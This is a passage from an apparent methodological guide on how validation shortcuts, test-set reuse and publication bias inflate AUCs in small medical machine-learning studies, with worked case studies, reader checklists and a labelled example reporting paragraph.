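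Harrell's correction has also overestimated AUC on data from real patients. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) built a random forest to predict suicide after mental health visits, using 9.6 million visits, 2,318 of which preceded a suicide. The bootstrap-corrected AUC was 0.88 and the cross-validated AUC was 0.83, but the forest reached only 0.81 on visits from later years. Each leaf of its trees had to contain at least 50,000 visits, so the forest could not memorize individual ones.

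*Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers*, a 2026 study of a blood cancer, comes closer to the extreme case. Its random forest had an apparent AUC of 1.000, or 0.989 after subtracting an estimated optimism of 0.011. Repeated ten-fold cross-validation gave 0.950. The researchers warn against relying on the corrected figure and treat their test set result as the main one.

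### Confidence intervals from folds

Many researchers calculate a confidence interval for a cross-validated AUC from the standard deviation of the fold AUCs. They divide it by the square root of the number of folds, as if each fold were a separate study. But any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share most of their patients, so the fold AUCs are not independent and the interval is too narrow.

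To measure how much too narrow the interval is, Roth set aside half of each of about 1,800 tabular datasets, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the resulting interval contained the AUC in the half set aside. The example in the table assumes fold AUCs of 0.72, 0.85, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.079.

| 95% interval | Share that contained the AUC in the other half | Example |
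|---|---|---|
| Average ± 1.96 × SD/√5 | 55% | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Average ± 2.78 × SD/√5 (t distribution) | 70% | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Average ± 1.96 × SD | 87% | 0.65 to 0.95 |

A correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which enlarges the variance to allow for shared training patients, reached about 76%. Rerunning the whole cross-validation on bootstrap samples reached 67% for logistic regression and only 22% for decision trees. The undivided standard deviation did best but still fell short of 95%. As in his leakage experiments, most of the datasets were large and none of the models was a neural network, so the percentages could differ for folds with eight positives.

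The standard error of 0.03 that Calle and colleagues give for both tasks is probably too small, because they also divided by the square root of the number of folds. A simple check for the 200-patient study is the Hanley–McNeil interval for 40 positive and 160 negative patients, which runs from 0.71 to 0.89 at an AUC of 0.80. A five-fold interval narrower than this, such as the first one in the table, implies more precision than 40 positives can provide.

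The same mistake affects comparisons between models. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies from high-impact journals that tested differences between models on cross-validation folds. Of these, 97% used a test that assumes the folds are independent, most often a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test. In simulations of a single ten-fold cross-validation, such tests found a difference between equally good models 19% of the time on average, instead of 5%. The rate approached 100% as the cross-validation was repeated more times.

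This also weakens a claim by Bors and colleagues that regional blood flow predicts events better than the overall average (0.734 against 0.705, p < 0.001). Their p-value comes from 100 overlapping splits, and with enough such splits almost any difference would produce a small p-value. Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which changes the cross-validation to yield pairs of independent results and uses them to estimate how strongly the folds depend on each other. The test splits the data in half, which would leave 20 positives in each half of the 200-patient study.

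### Checking a procedure with shuffled outcomes

Researchers can test a whole procedure for hidden bias by running it on data from which there is nothing to learn.

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that 40 random patients become "positive". Give all scans of one patient the same outcome.
2. Run the entire procedure again, including any choice of settings, epoch, seed or split.
3. Repeat with many different shuffles, ideally several hundred.
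4. Compare the real AUC with the shuffled ones.

The AUCs from shuffled labels should average about 0.5. If they average more, the procedure inflates its results. The share of these AUCs that equal or exceed the real one is a p-value for whether the model has learned anything.

Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Pseudoprogression versus Progression using Machine Learning Algorithm in Glioblastoma*, used a simple version of the check with scrambled outcomes. After treatment for glioblastoma, a brain tumor, a new bright area on a scan can mean that the cancer is growing or only that the treatment has irritated the tissue (pseudoprogression). They trained a network to tell the two apart on 59 patients from one hospital and tested it on 19 from another. With scrambled outcomes, the average AUC was 0.47 in ten-fold cross-validation and about 0.5 on the test patients. With the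 real outcomes, it was 0.72 in cross-validation and 0.83 on the test patients.

The scrambled results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence because Jang and colleagues describe only one scrambled test run. With 11 patients in one group and 8 in the other, the AUC of a useless network has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single run could easily give 0.4 or 0.6 whether or not the procedure was biased. The real test AUC of 0.83 is stronger evidence, since a useless network would reach it only about once in 100 tries. Jang and colleagues also tuned the number of epochs and other settings on the 59 training patients, and they don't mention repeating this on the scrambled outcomes. If they didn't, any optimism that tuning added to the 0.72 would not show up in the 0.47.

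If the researchers repeat every step, the check catches most of the problems that resampling can hide. For example, Harrell's correction would give the memorizing network an AUC of about 0.93 on shuffled outcomes, and leave-one-out cross-validation would give a weak model an AUC far below 0.5.

The check cannot detect bias that entered before the shuffling, such as bias from using settings from an earlier study of the same patients. It also cannot detect misleading differences between groups of patients. If most positive patients were scanned on one machine, a network could learn to recognize the machine and get a high AUC on the real outcomes. Shuffling breaks the link between machine and outcome, so the shuffled AUCs would still average 0.5.

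## Small samples and high AUCs in published medical studies

Several recent reviews found that smaller medical studies tend to report higher AUCs, even though a model trained on more patients should, on average, predict at least as well as the same model trained on fewer. Chance and selection can both raise the AUC more in a small test set than in a large one, so we would expect this pattern if researchers tend to publish their best results. However, most of the models in these reviews are regressions rather than neural networks, and the small studies differ from the large ones in ways other than size.

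### Three reviews of surgical complications

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covered 18 studies of models that predict whether the surgical join will leak after stomach cancer surgery. The models that had not been externally validated had a median AUC of 0.854, while the six that had been had a pooled AUC of 0.795.

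The highest AUC, 0.988, came from a study of 136 patients, 17 of whom had a leak. The lowest, 0.675, came from a study of 3,632 patients, 50 of whom had a leak. But the first model used blood tests from the fifth day after surgery, when a leak may already have started, and the second used only information from before the operation. Among the six externally validated models, the two that used postoperative measurements had a pooled AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.748 for the other four.

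The same six models had a pooled internal AUC of 0.856, 0.061 higher than their pooled external AUC. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.199), but the AUC fell in all six, by between 0.002 and 0.12. Some of the "internal" AUCs were measured on the training patients, so a fall was to be expected. Three of the six studies list a single hospital as their source of data, so their "external" patients probably came from the same hospital.

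*Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 models that predict whether air will keep escaping from the lung for days after an operation. Four had AUCs above 0.90. The table compares these four with two models from much larger studies.

| Patients | With the outcome (approx.) | AUC | AUC in patients kept out of fitting | Measurement beyond the usual ones |
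|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 15 | 0.914 | Not tested | Breathing efficiency during exercise |
| 131 | 21 | 0.914 | Not tested | Emphysema score |
| 325 | 59 | 0.911 | Not tested | Air flow three hours after surgery |
| 539 | 98 | 0.909 | 0.918 | Air leak on the first day |
| 6,236 | 705 | 0.68 | 0.63 | None |
| 30,926 | 2,134 | 0.71 | 0.69 | None |

Du and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with overfitting. This is plausible for the three models that were not tested in separate patients, but all four small studies also had information that the large ones lacked. A patient whose lung leaks on the first day is more likely to have a leak on the fifth, and the model that used first-day leaks did equally well in separate patients. In the study of 131 patients, leaving out the emphysema score lowered the AUC from 0.914 to 0.864.

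*Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of models that predict a drop in blood pressure soon after anesthesia begins. The pooled AUC was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.91) in the ten studies with fewer than 1,000 patients and 0.78 (0.73 to 0.83) in the four with at least 3,000, so the intervals overlap. The best model was a neural network in two studies, with an AUC of 0.893 on 1,311 patients in one and 0.72 on 1,956 in the other.

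In a study of 318 patients, one random forest had an AUC of 1.000 on patients treated later at the same hospital. Meng and colleagues blame overfitting, and mention leakage or chance as possible causes. Overfitting alone probably doesn't explain the perfect AUC, because it would lower the AUC on later patients. Leakage is more likely, for example if some of the later patients were also in the training data.

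Only one of the 17 models was tested at another institution, where its AUC was 0.654, far below the pooled 0.81. Its AUC was only 0.701 on its own hospital's patients, so moving to new patients accounts for less than a third of the gap from the pooled AUC.

### Other reviews, including exceptions

In *Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer*, the number of cancers in a validation cohort explained 42% of the variation in the C-index among patients with newly diagnosed diabetes. The C-index was often above 0.85 in cohorts with fewer than 50 cancers and around 0.75 to 0.80 in those with more than 300. In psychiatric brain imaging, according to *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, small studies have reported accuracies of up to 95%, while large studies on the same diagnostic question reached 60% to 65%.

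Not every review found higher AUCs in smaller studies. In *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, studies with at least 200 patients had a pooled AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for smaller ones. In the lung-nodule review *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, smaller studies had higher specificity but lower sensitivity.

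The quality of a study may matter more than its size. The carotid studies with a low risk of bias had a pooled AUC of 0.86, against 0.95 for the rest. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* found a similar gap among models that predict death after a heart valve procedure, with an AUC of 0.895 in five studies with a high risk of bias and 0.747 in 15 others. After adjustment for the strength of validation and the timing of the predictors, the difference was still 0.118 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.179). But in *AI Models for Predicting Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) and Post-AKI Mortality*, restricting the analysis to studies with a low risk of bias barely changed the AUC.

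### Too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Many medical papers call an AUC above 0.7 "acceptable" and one above 0.8 "excellent". These labels have no scientific basis, but they give researchers a reason to prefer 0.71 to 0.69. To look for signs of this preference, one research team downloaded PubMed, the main index of medical papers, in July 2022. A program searched more than 19 million abstracts and found AUCs in 96,986 of them. After the team removed confidence limits, about 214,000 AUC estimates remained.

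The team counted the estimates in bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. If nobody adjusted or selected results to pass a threshold, the counts should stay close to the curve. Instead, there were thousands more values than the curve predicted just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These excesses remained when the team kept only the highest AUC in each abstract. The same pattern appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results. This suggests that authors cause much of the excess before journals make any decision.

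The counts cannot show how the excesses arose. Researchers may have reanalyzed their data until the AUC passed a threshold, or calculated several AUCs and left out the lower ones. The analysis did not separate neural networks from other models, or studies with a validation set from those without. The method also detects only results just past a round number. If a team picks the best of ten networks on a small test set and reports 0.85 instead of 0.70, its result does not add to any of the three excesses.

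### From internal to external AUC

If a test set has taken over the work of a validation set, the AUC should fall when someone tests the model on new patients. Published falls vary widely:

- In *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease*, the pooled AUC was 0.839 in internal validation and 0.830 in external validation.
- In *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture*, it was 0.88 on the training patients, 0.72 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation.
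- In *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*, it was 0.83 in internal validation and 0.87 in external validation. Without one small study, the internal figure fell to 0.78.
- In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, one image-based network had an AUC of 0.864 internally and 0.931 at another hospital.
- In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, one voice model fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings, while several brain-scan models kept their performance.

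Pooled comparisons like the first three are hard to interpret because the two pools mostly contain different models. The diabetic kidney review, for example, had internal results from 25 studies but external results from only eight. Even when the same model is tested at two hospitals, the patients, scanners and outcome definitions can differ. These differences can lower the AUC even if the first one wasn't inflated, and they can raise it if the new patients are easier to classify. The eye cancer review suggests that the rise to 0.931 reflects a difference in how often tumors became malignant.

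*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) reports a median fall of 0.09 across 100 imaging studies and finds that training set size did not predict the fall. The paper deserves little weight because its search returned exactly 100 records and all of them met the criteria.

### Evidence from neural networks

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) lists published networks for brain scans whose papers either showed data leakage or left it unclear whether there was any. Ten of these networks had a reported accuracy in separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. Eight exceeded 86%, including one that reached 100%. According to *On the design of convolutional neural networks for automatic detection* (2019), networks without leakage reached 72% to 86%.

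Researchers who tune a network on their only held-out patients have no independent test set, which the comparison counted as one kind of leakage. But the comparison combined this with other mistakes, such as putting scans of one patient in both the training and test sets. In one study, that mistake alone raised the accuracy of three-way classification from 52% to 84%.

Other reviews of imaging studies mainly show how little there is to compare. Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies whose researchers described their data as small. These datasets ranged from 16 to 299,000 images, and only four studies explicitly reported external validation. *Artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnostic imaging* covers 148 studies that developed models, of which 48 stated the number of training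 patients and only 16 stated the number used for tuning. A reader cannot tell how many of the other 132 had no validation set and how many just did not describe it.

Claims that one network beats another are also weakly supported. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that their new method was better than earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. The median margin was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. A test set would need at least eight times as many images to support a margin that small.

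The earlier finding that 86% of classification papers had more than a 5% probability of a false claim is based on 43 of these papers. In 58% of them, the probability exceeded 30%. The maximum is 50%, at which the ranking is no better than a coin toss. These figures measure the role of chance in the rankings, not inflation of the scores. They also do not distinguish studies with a validation set from those without one, because a held-out group counted as a test set even if the paper called it "validation".

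### Other explanations for high AUCs in small studies

Selective publication can produce the pattern even if every study is sound. The results of small studies vary more, and if only the good ones appear in print, the published average is too high. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, combined this with overfitting to the test set in one model:

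reported accuracy = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance error

Here n is the number of patients and A is the accuracy that a model would approach with unlimited data. The negative term αn^β shrinks toward zero as n grows, because models learn more from larger samples. The term ζ/√n is the inflation from reusing the test set, and the chance error has a standard deviation of c/√n. The table uses one of their simulated cases (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, c = 0.50) and assumes that teams publish only accuracies above 0.80.

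| | 50 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Average accuracy that teams measure | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average accuracy that they publish | 0.85 | 0.81 |

True accuracy rises with more patients, but published accuracy falls. In this example, reusing the test set hides the benefit of a larger sample, but published accuracy falls only because of selective publication.

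Saidi and colleagues then used published accuracies to estimate A for several brain disorders. For Alzheimer's disease they got 0.88, and a later study of 85,721 people reported 0.91. For schizophrenia they got 0.73 (interval 0.70 to 0.81), and a study of 1,100 people reported 0.80. For autism they got 0.87, but a study of 1,026 people reported only 0.75, well below the interval for their autism estimate. Their method assumes that overfitting and selective publication cause the whole downward trend, so it cannot test other explanations.

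Funnel plots, which compare each result with its precision, are a common test for missing studies, but they are unreliable for AUCs. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* reports strong asymmetry in such a plot as evidence of publication bias. However, an AUC near 1 has a smaller standard error than a moderate one. With 20 positive and 80 negative patients, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.035 at an AUC of 0.95 and 0.067 at 0.75. A plot of untransformed AUCs can therefore be asymmetric even if no study is missing.

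*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* provides the clearest evidence that chance contributes to high scores in small studies. The study drew samples of various sizes from one collection of patients and applied the same method to each, so the small samples did not come from easier patients or better measurements. They still produced more misleading accuracies, some of them far too high. This was mainly because they had few test patients, not because they had few training patients. The study used a linear classifier, but a small test set has this effect with any type of model.

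Small studies may also include patients who are easier to classify. Many compare clear cases with healthy people, while large cohorts include the doubtful cases that doctors see daily. The pancreatic cancer review raises this possibility for cohorts to which researchers had added extra cancer patients. The effect can be large. The blood signature for sepsis, for example, was far worse at identifying sepsis among intensive care patients than at distinguishing septic patients from healthy volunteers. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) points out that very few studies have applied the same analysis to both a large mixed cohort and a small, carefully selected one.

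The third alternative explanation is that small studies more often use better measurements, because these are expensive. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the recorded variables limit how well any model can perform. Its example is dementia, where a model using only insurance claims from 117,895 people performed modestly, while many smaller studies with brain scans or memory-clinic data had AUCs above 0.85.

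Comparisons between studies cannot settle the question, but Chowdhury and colleagues also added variables within a single dataset, predicting diabetes in 253,680 people who had answered a telephone survey. The AUC was 0.749 with only people's ratings of their own health, and 0.816 after adding reported diagnoses and body mass index. This gain of 0.07 is about as large as the gap between small and large studies in the hypotension review.

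### The share due to missing validation sets

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a missing validation set on published AUCs. The reviews do not record which studies lacked one, or whether those studies used the test patients to choose an epoch or a network. Bias ratings do not isolate the effect either, because they combine many faults. Most of the leak studies, for example, received a poor rating simply for having too few events. The difference of 0.118 in the heart valve review could therefore have several causes, and it rests on only five high-risk studies.

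Under the formula for selection on a test set, picking the best of ten equally good networks adds between 0.03 and 0.15 to an AUC of 0.70 when 10 of 50 test patients are positive. Selection could therefore explain the gaps of about 0.06 in the leak and hypotension reviews, but so could better measurements or easier patients. To test this directly, researchers could repeatedly draw samples with 40 positive patients from a large set of scans. They would train the same networks on each sample with fixed settings, with selection on a validation set, and with selection on the test set, then compare each reported AUC with the AUC on the remaining patients.

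## Judging and reporting a study that had no validation set

Readers usually have to infer from the paper how researchers managed without a validation set. The patient counts and description of training are usually enough to estimate how far to trust the AUC.

### Seven checks

1. **Count the positive patients in the training and test sets.** If the paper gives only a total, multiply it by the share of patients in each set. Few training positives suggest a weak network. In the test set, with four negatives per positive and an AUC near 0.80, the 95% interval extends about 0.55/√P either side, where P is the number of positive test patients. That is 0.16 for 12 positives and 0.09 for 40.

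2. **Find what fixed the stopping point and every other setting.** A number of epochs chosen beforehand adds no bias. If the researchers kept the epoch that did best on about ten positive test patients, the AUC is probably 0.03 to 0.05 too high. In large datasets the excess is nearer 0.01. Baygin and colleagues count any patients used for early stopping or tuning as development data, whatever the paper calls them.

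3. **Find where reused settings came from.** Settings from unrelated patients add no bias. Settings from an earlier study of the same patients can. If that study compared about ten combinations on 200 patients, the excess is probably 0.03 at most.

4. **Count the models, seeds and splits that the researchers tried.** With about ten positive test patients, reporting the best of ten similar networks adds about 0.07, and reporting the best of ten splits adds about 0.12. If the paper lists every result, the reader can average them, which gives a fairer figure than the best one.

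5. **Check that the researchers split the patients before any oversampling.** If they oversampled first, a flexible model's AUC can easily be 0.1 or more too high in a small study, though a penalized regression's may hardly change. All scans from one patient should also be in the same set.

6. **Recompute the interval from the number of patients.** If the published interval is much narrower than Hanley and McNeil's formula gives, the researchers may have counted scans, folds or repeated splits as if they were patients. The counts can also expose errors, because sensitivity multiplied by the number of positives has to come to a whole number, apart from rounding.

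7. **Compare the network with a simple model on the same test patients.** With 12 positives, two AUCs can differ by about 0.11 through chance alone, even if the models make similar errors. Without a simple model for comparison, a reader can't tell whether the network adds anything to age and a routine blood test.

The amounts in checks 2 to 4 should not be added, because they often describe the same search. If a paper does not answer one of these questions, the bias is unknown, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of a mistake.

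### Default settings and 84 test patients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation analysis and recurrence evaluation system for patients with recurrent hepatolithiasis*, predicted whether stones in the bile ducts of the liver would recur after surgery. They had 488 patients from five hospitals and tested on the 84 patients from two of those hospitals. They said they had no validation set because their dataset was small and earlier research suggested that default settings often work best on small datasets.

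The paper gives the number of recurrences only for all 488 patients together, 44 within one year and 135 within five. If recurrence was equally common in the training and test sets, the test set had about 8 recurrences within one year and 23 within five. The training set had about 36 and 112, or 0.4 and 1.3 for each of the 84 predictors.

The default settings add no bias, and Li and colleagues describe changing them in only one way. They weighted a missed recurrence four times as heavily as a false alarm, which they justified on clinical grounds. However, a note under their results table refers to "optimal parameters", which is hard to reconcile with using the defaults.

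Li and colleagues compared nine kinds of model by ten-fold cross-validation on the training patients. Two kinds of boosted trees did best, XGBoost with an AUC of 0.84 and LightGBM with 0.83. They considered this difference trivial and chose between the two on the test set. This is test-set selection, but it raised the average test AUC by only about 0.01. The better model at each of the five time points averaged 0.926, compared with 0.915 for XGBoost alone and 0.917 for LightGBM alone.

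A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues concluded the models were not overfitted because the test AUCs were higher than the cross-validated ones. A cross-validated AUC already comes from patients the model did not train on, so overfitting lowers both figures. Measuring overfitting would require the apparent AUC. The gap of about 0.08 could easily be due to chance, since with so few recurrences in the test set, the test AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 if the true AUC is 0.84. Patients at the two test hospitals may also have been easier to classify.

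The highest test AUC was 0.981, for recurrence within one year. With 8 recurrences, its interval, calculated on the logit scale, runs from 0.58 to 1.00. In new patients, an AUC near 0.84 is more likely than one above 0.90. Even 0.84 may be too high, because Li and colleagues balanced the classes with ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE, and do not make clear whether they did this before or after dividing the patients into folds.

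Li and colleagues' comparison with regression also overstates the newer methods' advantage. They contrast LightGBM's 0.981 with the 0.754 that a regression reached in their earlier work, but on the same 84 test patients, logistic regression had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.839. The neural network averaged 0.816 over the five time points and logistic regression 0.819, so an untuned network had no advantage over a regression here. Readers can see this only because Li and colleagues reported all nine models at all five time points, which many papers do not do.

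### The best of ten splits

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting cardiovascular events in hemodialysis patients*, had a validation set but used it to choose the data split. They tried to predict heart attacks and other cardiovascular events from tongue photographs and 90 clinical measurements in 506 dialysis patients, 120 of whom had such an event. They randomly divided the 348 patients from two hospitals into training and validation sets ten times and kept the division with the highest validation AUC. That division had 57 events in the training set and 20 in the validation set.

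Zou and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best split may cause "a slight optimistic bias", but the formula for the best of several attempts suggests a larger one. With 20 events and a true AUC of 0.75, the best of ten splits would have a validation AUC about 0.09 too high on average. However, they also held out all 158 patients from a third hospital, 43 of them with events, and they state that these patients played no part in developing the models. This was a good remedy, because choosing a lucky split at two hospitals cannot inflate the AUC at another.

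The published test results seem to include the validation patients as well as those 158 patients. The best model using only tongue images had a reported sensitivity of 0.714, which is impossible with 43 events, since detecting 30 gives 0.698 and detecting 31 gives 0.721. The reported specificity of 0.840 is also impossible with the hospital's 115 patients without events. Adding the 20 validation events to the 43 external ones makes 63, and 45 out of 63 gives 0.714. Adding the 85 validation patients without events to the 115 makes 200, and 168 out of 200 gives 0.840.

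Other rows of the table and the width of the published confidence interval fit the same totals. The most likely explanation is that the researchers combined the two groups by mistake when they prepared the table. If so, almost a third of the "external" events come from the hand-picked split. The tongue model's AUC of 0.786 would then be about 0.03 too high, and the AUC at the third hospital alone remains unpublished.

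The claim that tongue images predict better than clinical measurements is better supported than the AUC. Zou and colleagues reported all four algorithms for each type of data, and the average test AUC was 0.745 with tongue images and 0.660 with clinical measurements. This gap of 0.085 is only slightly smaller than the gap of 0.104 between the best model of each type, so the advantage of tongue images does not depend on picking the best algorithm. They also calculated their preprocessing statistics only from training patients. But they set the hyperparameters after "preliminary experiments" and did not say which patients these involved, and there were more than 1,300 candidate features from the tongue images for 57 training events.

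### Fixed settings that were not quite fixed

*Detection of hypoplastic left heart syndrome anatomy from cardiovascular magnetic resonance images* used scans from 46 patients with a severe heart defect and 33 healthy controls, too few for a separate test set. A network located seven landmarks in each heart scan, and a simple linear classifier used their positions to separate patients from controls. In five-fold cross-validation, this method classified 78 of the 79 people correctly (98.7%).

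They describe their method as cross-validation "on fixed hyper-parameters", but they also describe a search over the network's size, using the same five folds.

| Filters in the network's first layer | Correct out of 79 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 96.2% |
| 6 (reported as the final network) | 78 | 98.7% |
| 9 | 71 | 89.9% |

The average accuracy across the three sizes is 94.9%. If the sizes were equally good, the search added almost four percentage points to the reported accuracy. If six filters really are better, it added less. Changing the depth of part of the network made no difference. Nested cross-validation would have removed the doubt, and it was feasible at 20 minutes per network. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the weaker results, which are needed to estimate the bias.

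Even without selection, 78 correct out of 79 gives a 95% interval from 93% to nearly 100%. A network that classified the scans directly reached 98.8%, which also corresponds to one mistake, in a fold of 16 people instead of 15. So the landmarks did not improve accuracy. The researchers preferred them because a direct classifier might rely on technical differences between scans, whereas doctors can check the position of a heart valve.

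The high accuracy is believable because the task is easy. The defect and the operations that treat it greatly change the heart's anatomy, and the classifier made no mistakes when it used landmarks marked by a cardiologist. The researchers note that doctors already know the diagnosis by the time of the scan and propose the method mainly for finding positions in the images. The result provides little evidence about conditions that change the anatomy less.

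### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI cover

Collins and colleagues stress that their reporting checklist, TRIPOD+AI, does not prescribe how to develop a model and is not a tool for judging quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is such a tool, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Assessors answer each on a scale from "yes" to "no", or choose "no information".

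| Topic | What researchers report under TRIPOD+AI | What assessors judge with PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | How they arrived at the size of the development and evaluation sets, and why each is sufficient; the number of patients and events in each analysis, including tuning | Whether the size was reasonable, separately for development and evaluation |
| Settings and tuning | All steps in building the model, including any tuning | Whether the researchers used methods to address overfitting; there is no separate question on tuning |
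| Splitting and resampling | How they used the data, including whether they divided it | Whether there is evidence that they avoided leakage, and whether they repeated every development step in each round of resampling |
| Class imbalance | Why and how they corrected it, and whether they recalibrated the model afterward | Whether they recalibrated the model, and whether they evaluated it on data without the correction |
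| Precision | Confidence intervals for performance | Whether the evaluation sample was large enough |
| Protocol | Where to find it, or a statement that there was none | No question |

Neither list has a specific item on how many seeds, epochs or splits the researchers tried, or how often they scored models on the test set. A careful author would report these under "all model building steps", but a paper can appear to satisfy the checklist without them. PROBAST+AI's glossary says that evaluation data should ideally be separate from any data used for tuning or choosing a model, so an assessor can raise the problem under leakage.

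Moons and colleagues separate the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation. They note that assessors can have high confidence in the performance estimates of a poorly developed model. A study with 28 training positives, fixed settings and one untouched test set is an example. Moons and colleagues also warn against confusing bias with imprecision, and a test set with 12 positives causes imprecision. However, one of the evaluation questions is about sample size, so an assessor may rate such a study as having a high risk of bias. A single "no" does not require that rating, and the assessor should explain whether the study's problem is bias or imprecision.

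Poor reporting limits both tools. The 2026 review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older version of PROBAST, partly because many of the studies it covered reported so little about leakage and tuning that the new version would mostly have measured missing information. Reviewers who want to measure missing information can use the scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025). *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions that readers and journal reviewers can use for a quicker first look.

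### A model paragraph for a study with 40 positives

The text below shows how the researchers in the 200-patient study could report their work. The dates and results are invented, and the intervals are as wide as they would be with 12 positive test patients.

> We included all 200 eligible patients, 40 of whom had the disease. This is too few to develop a reliable model or measure its performance precisely, so we consider the study exploratory. We randomly assigned 140 patients (28 positive) to training and 60 (12 positive) to testing, and kept all scans from one patient in the same set. We did not set aside a validation set, because it would have contained only about six positive patients. We fixed every setting in a protocol that we registered on March 3, 2025, before training any network on these patients. We trained a pretrained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs (250 updates) with a batch size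 of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and kept the final weights. We had chosen these settings on 150 public scans, none from our patients. We did not use early stopping, oversampling or class weights. We trained five networks that differed only in their seed (1 to 5) and averaged their scores for each patient. One run failed at epoch 12 because of a hardware fault, and we repeated it with the same seed. We trained no other networks on these patients. We scored the test patients once, on May 12, 2025, and changed nothing afterward. The averaged scores had an AUC of 0.80 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.92, calculated on the logit scale). The individual networks had AUCs of 0.76, 0.77, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.82. A penalized logistic regression on age and lesion size, specified in the same protocol, had an AUC of 0.74. The difference was 0.06 (bootstrap interval −0.10 to 0.22). The network probably ranks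 patients better than chance, but we cannot tell whether it is better than the regression or good enough for clinical use. The intervals do not include the variation from training on different patients.

The date of the protocol is convincing only if the researchers could not have seen the test results earlier. With existing hospital records, they may have had the outcomes for years. A colleague outside the team can keep the test patients' outcomes, receive the model's scores and return the AUC. The code should also have a dated version from before the colleague calculates the AUC.

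Researchers who prefer repeated cross-validation can report the folds, the number of repetitions and the average AUC instead of the split. They would then calculate the confidence interval from about 40 positives instead of 12. Their "one look" is one run of the whole procedure, and if they change a setting after seeing the result, they need to report both runs.

A team that has already checked the test AUC at every epoch cannot undo this by retraining for the same number of epochs, because it chose that number using the test patients. It can still call those patients a validation set, report the AUC of every run, and state that it has no independent test result. Scoring a new group of patients once with the existing network would then give an unbiased AUC for patients like those, even if the group is small and comes from another hospital.
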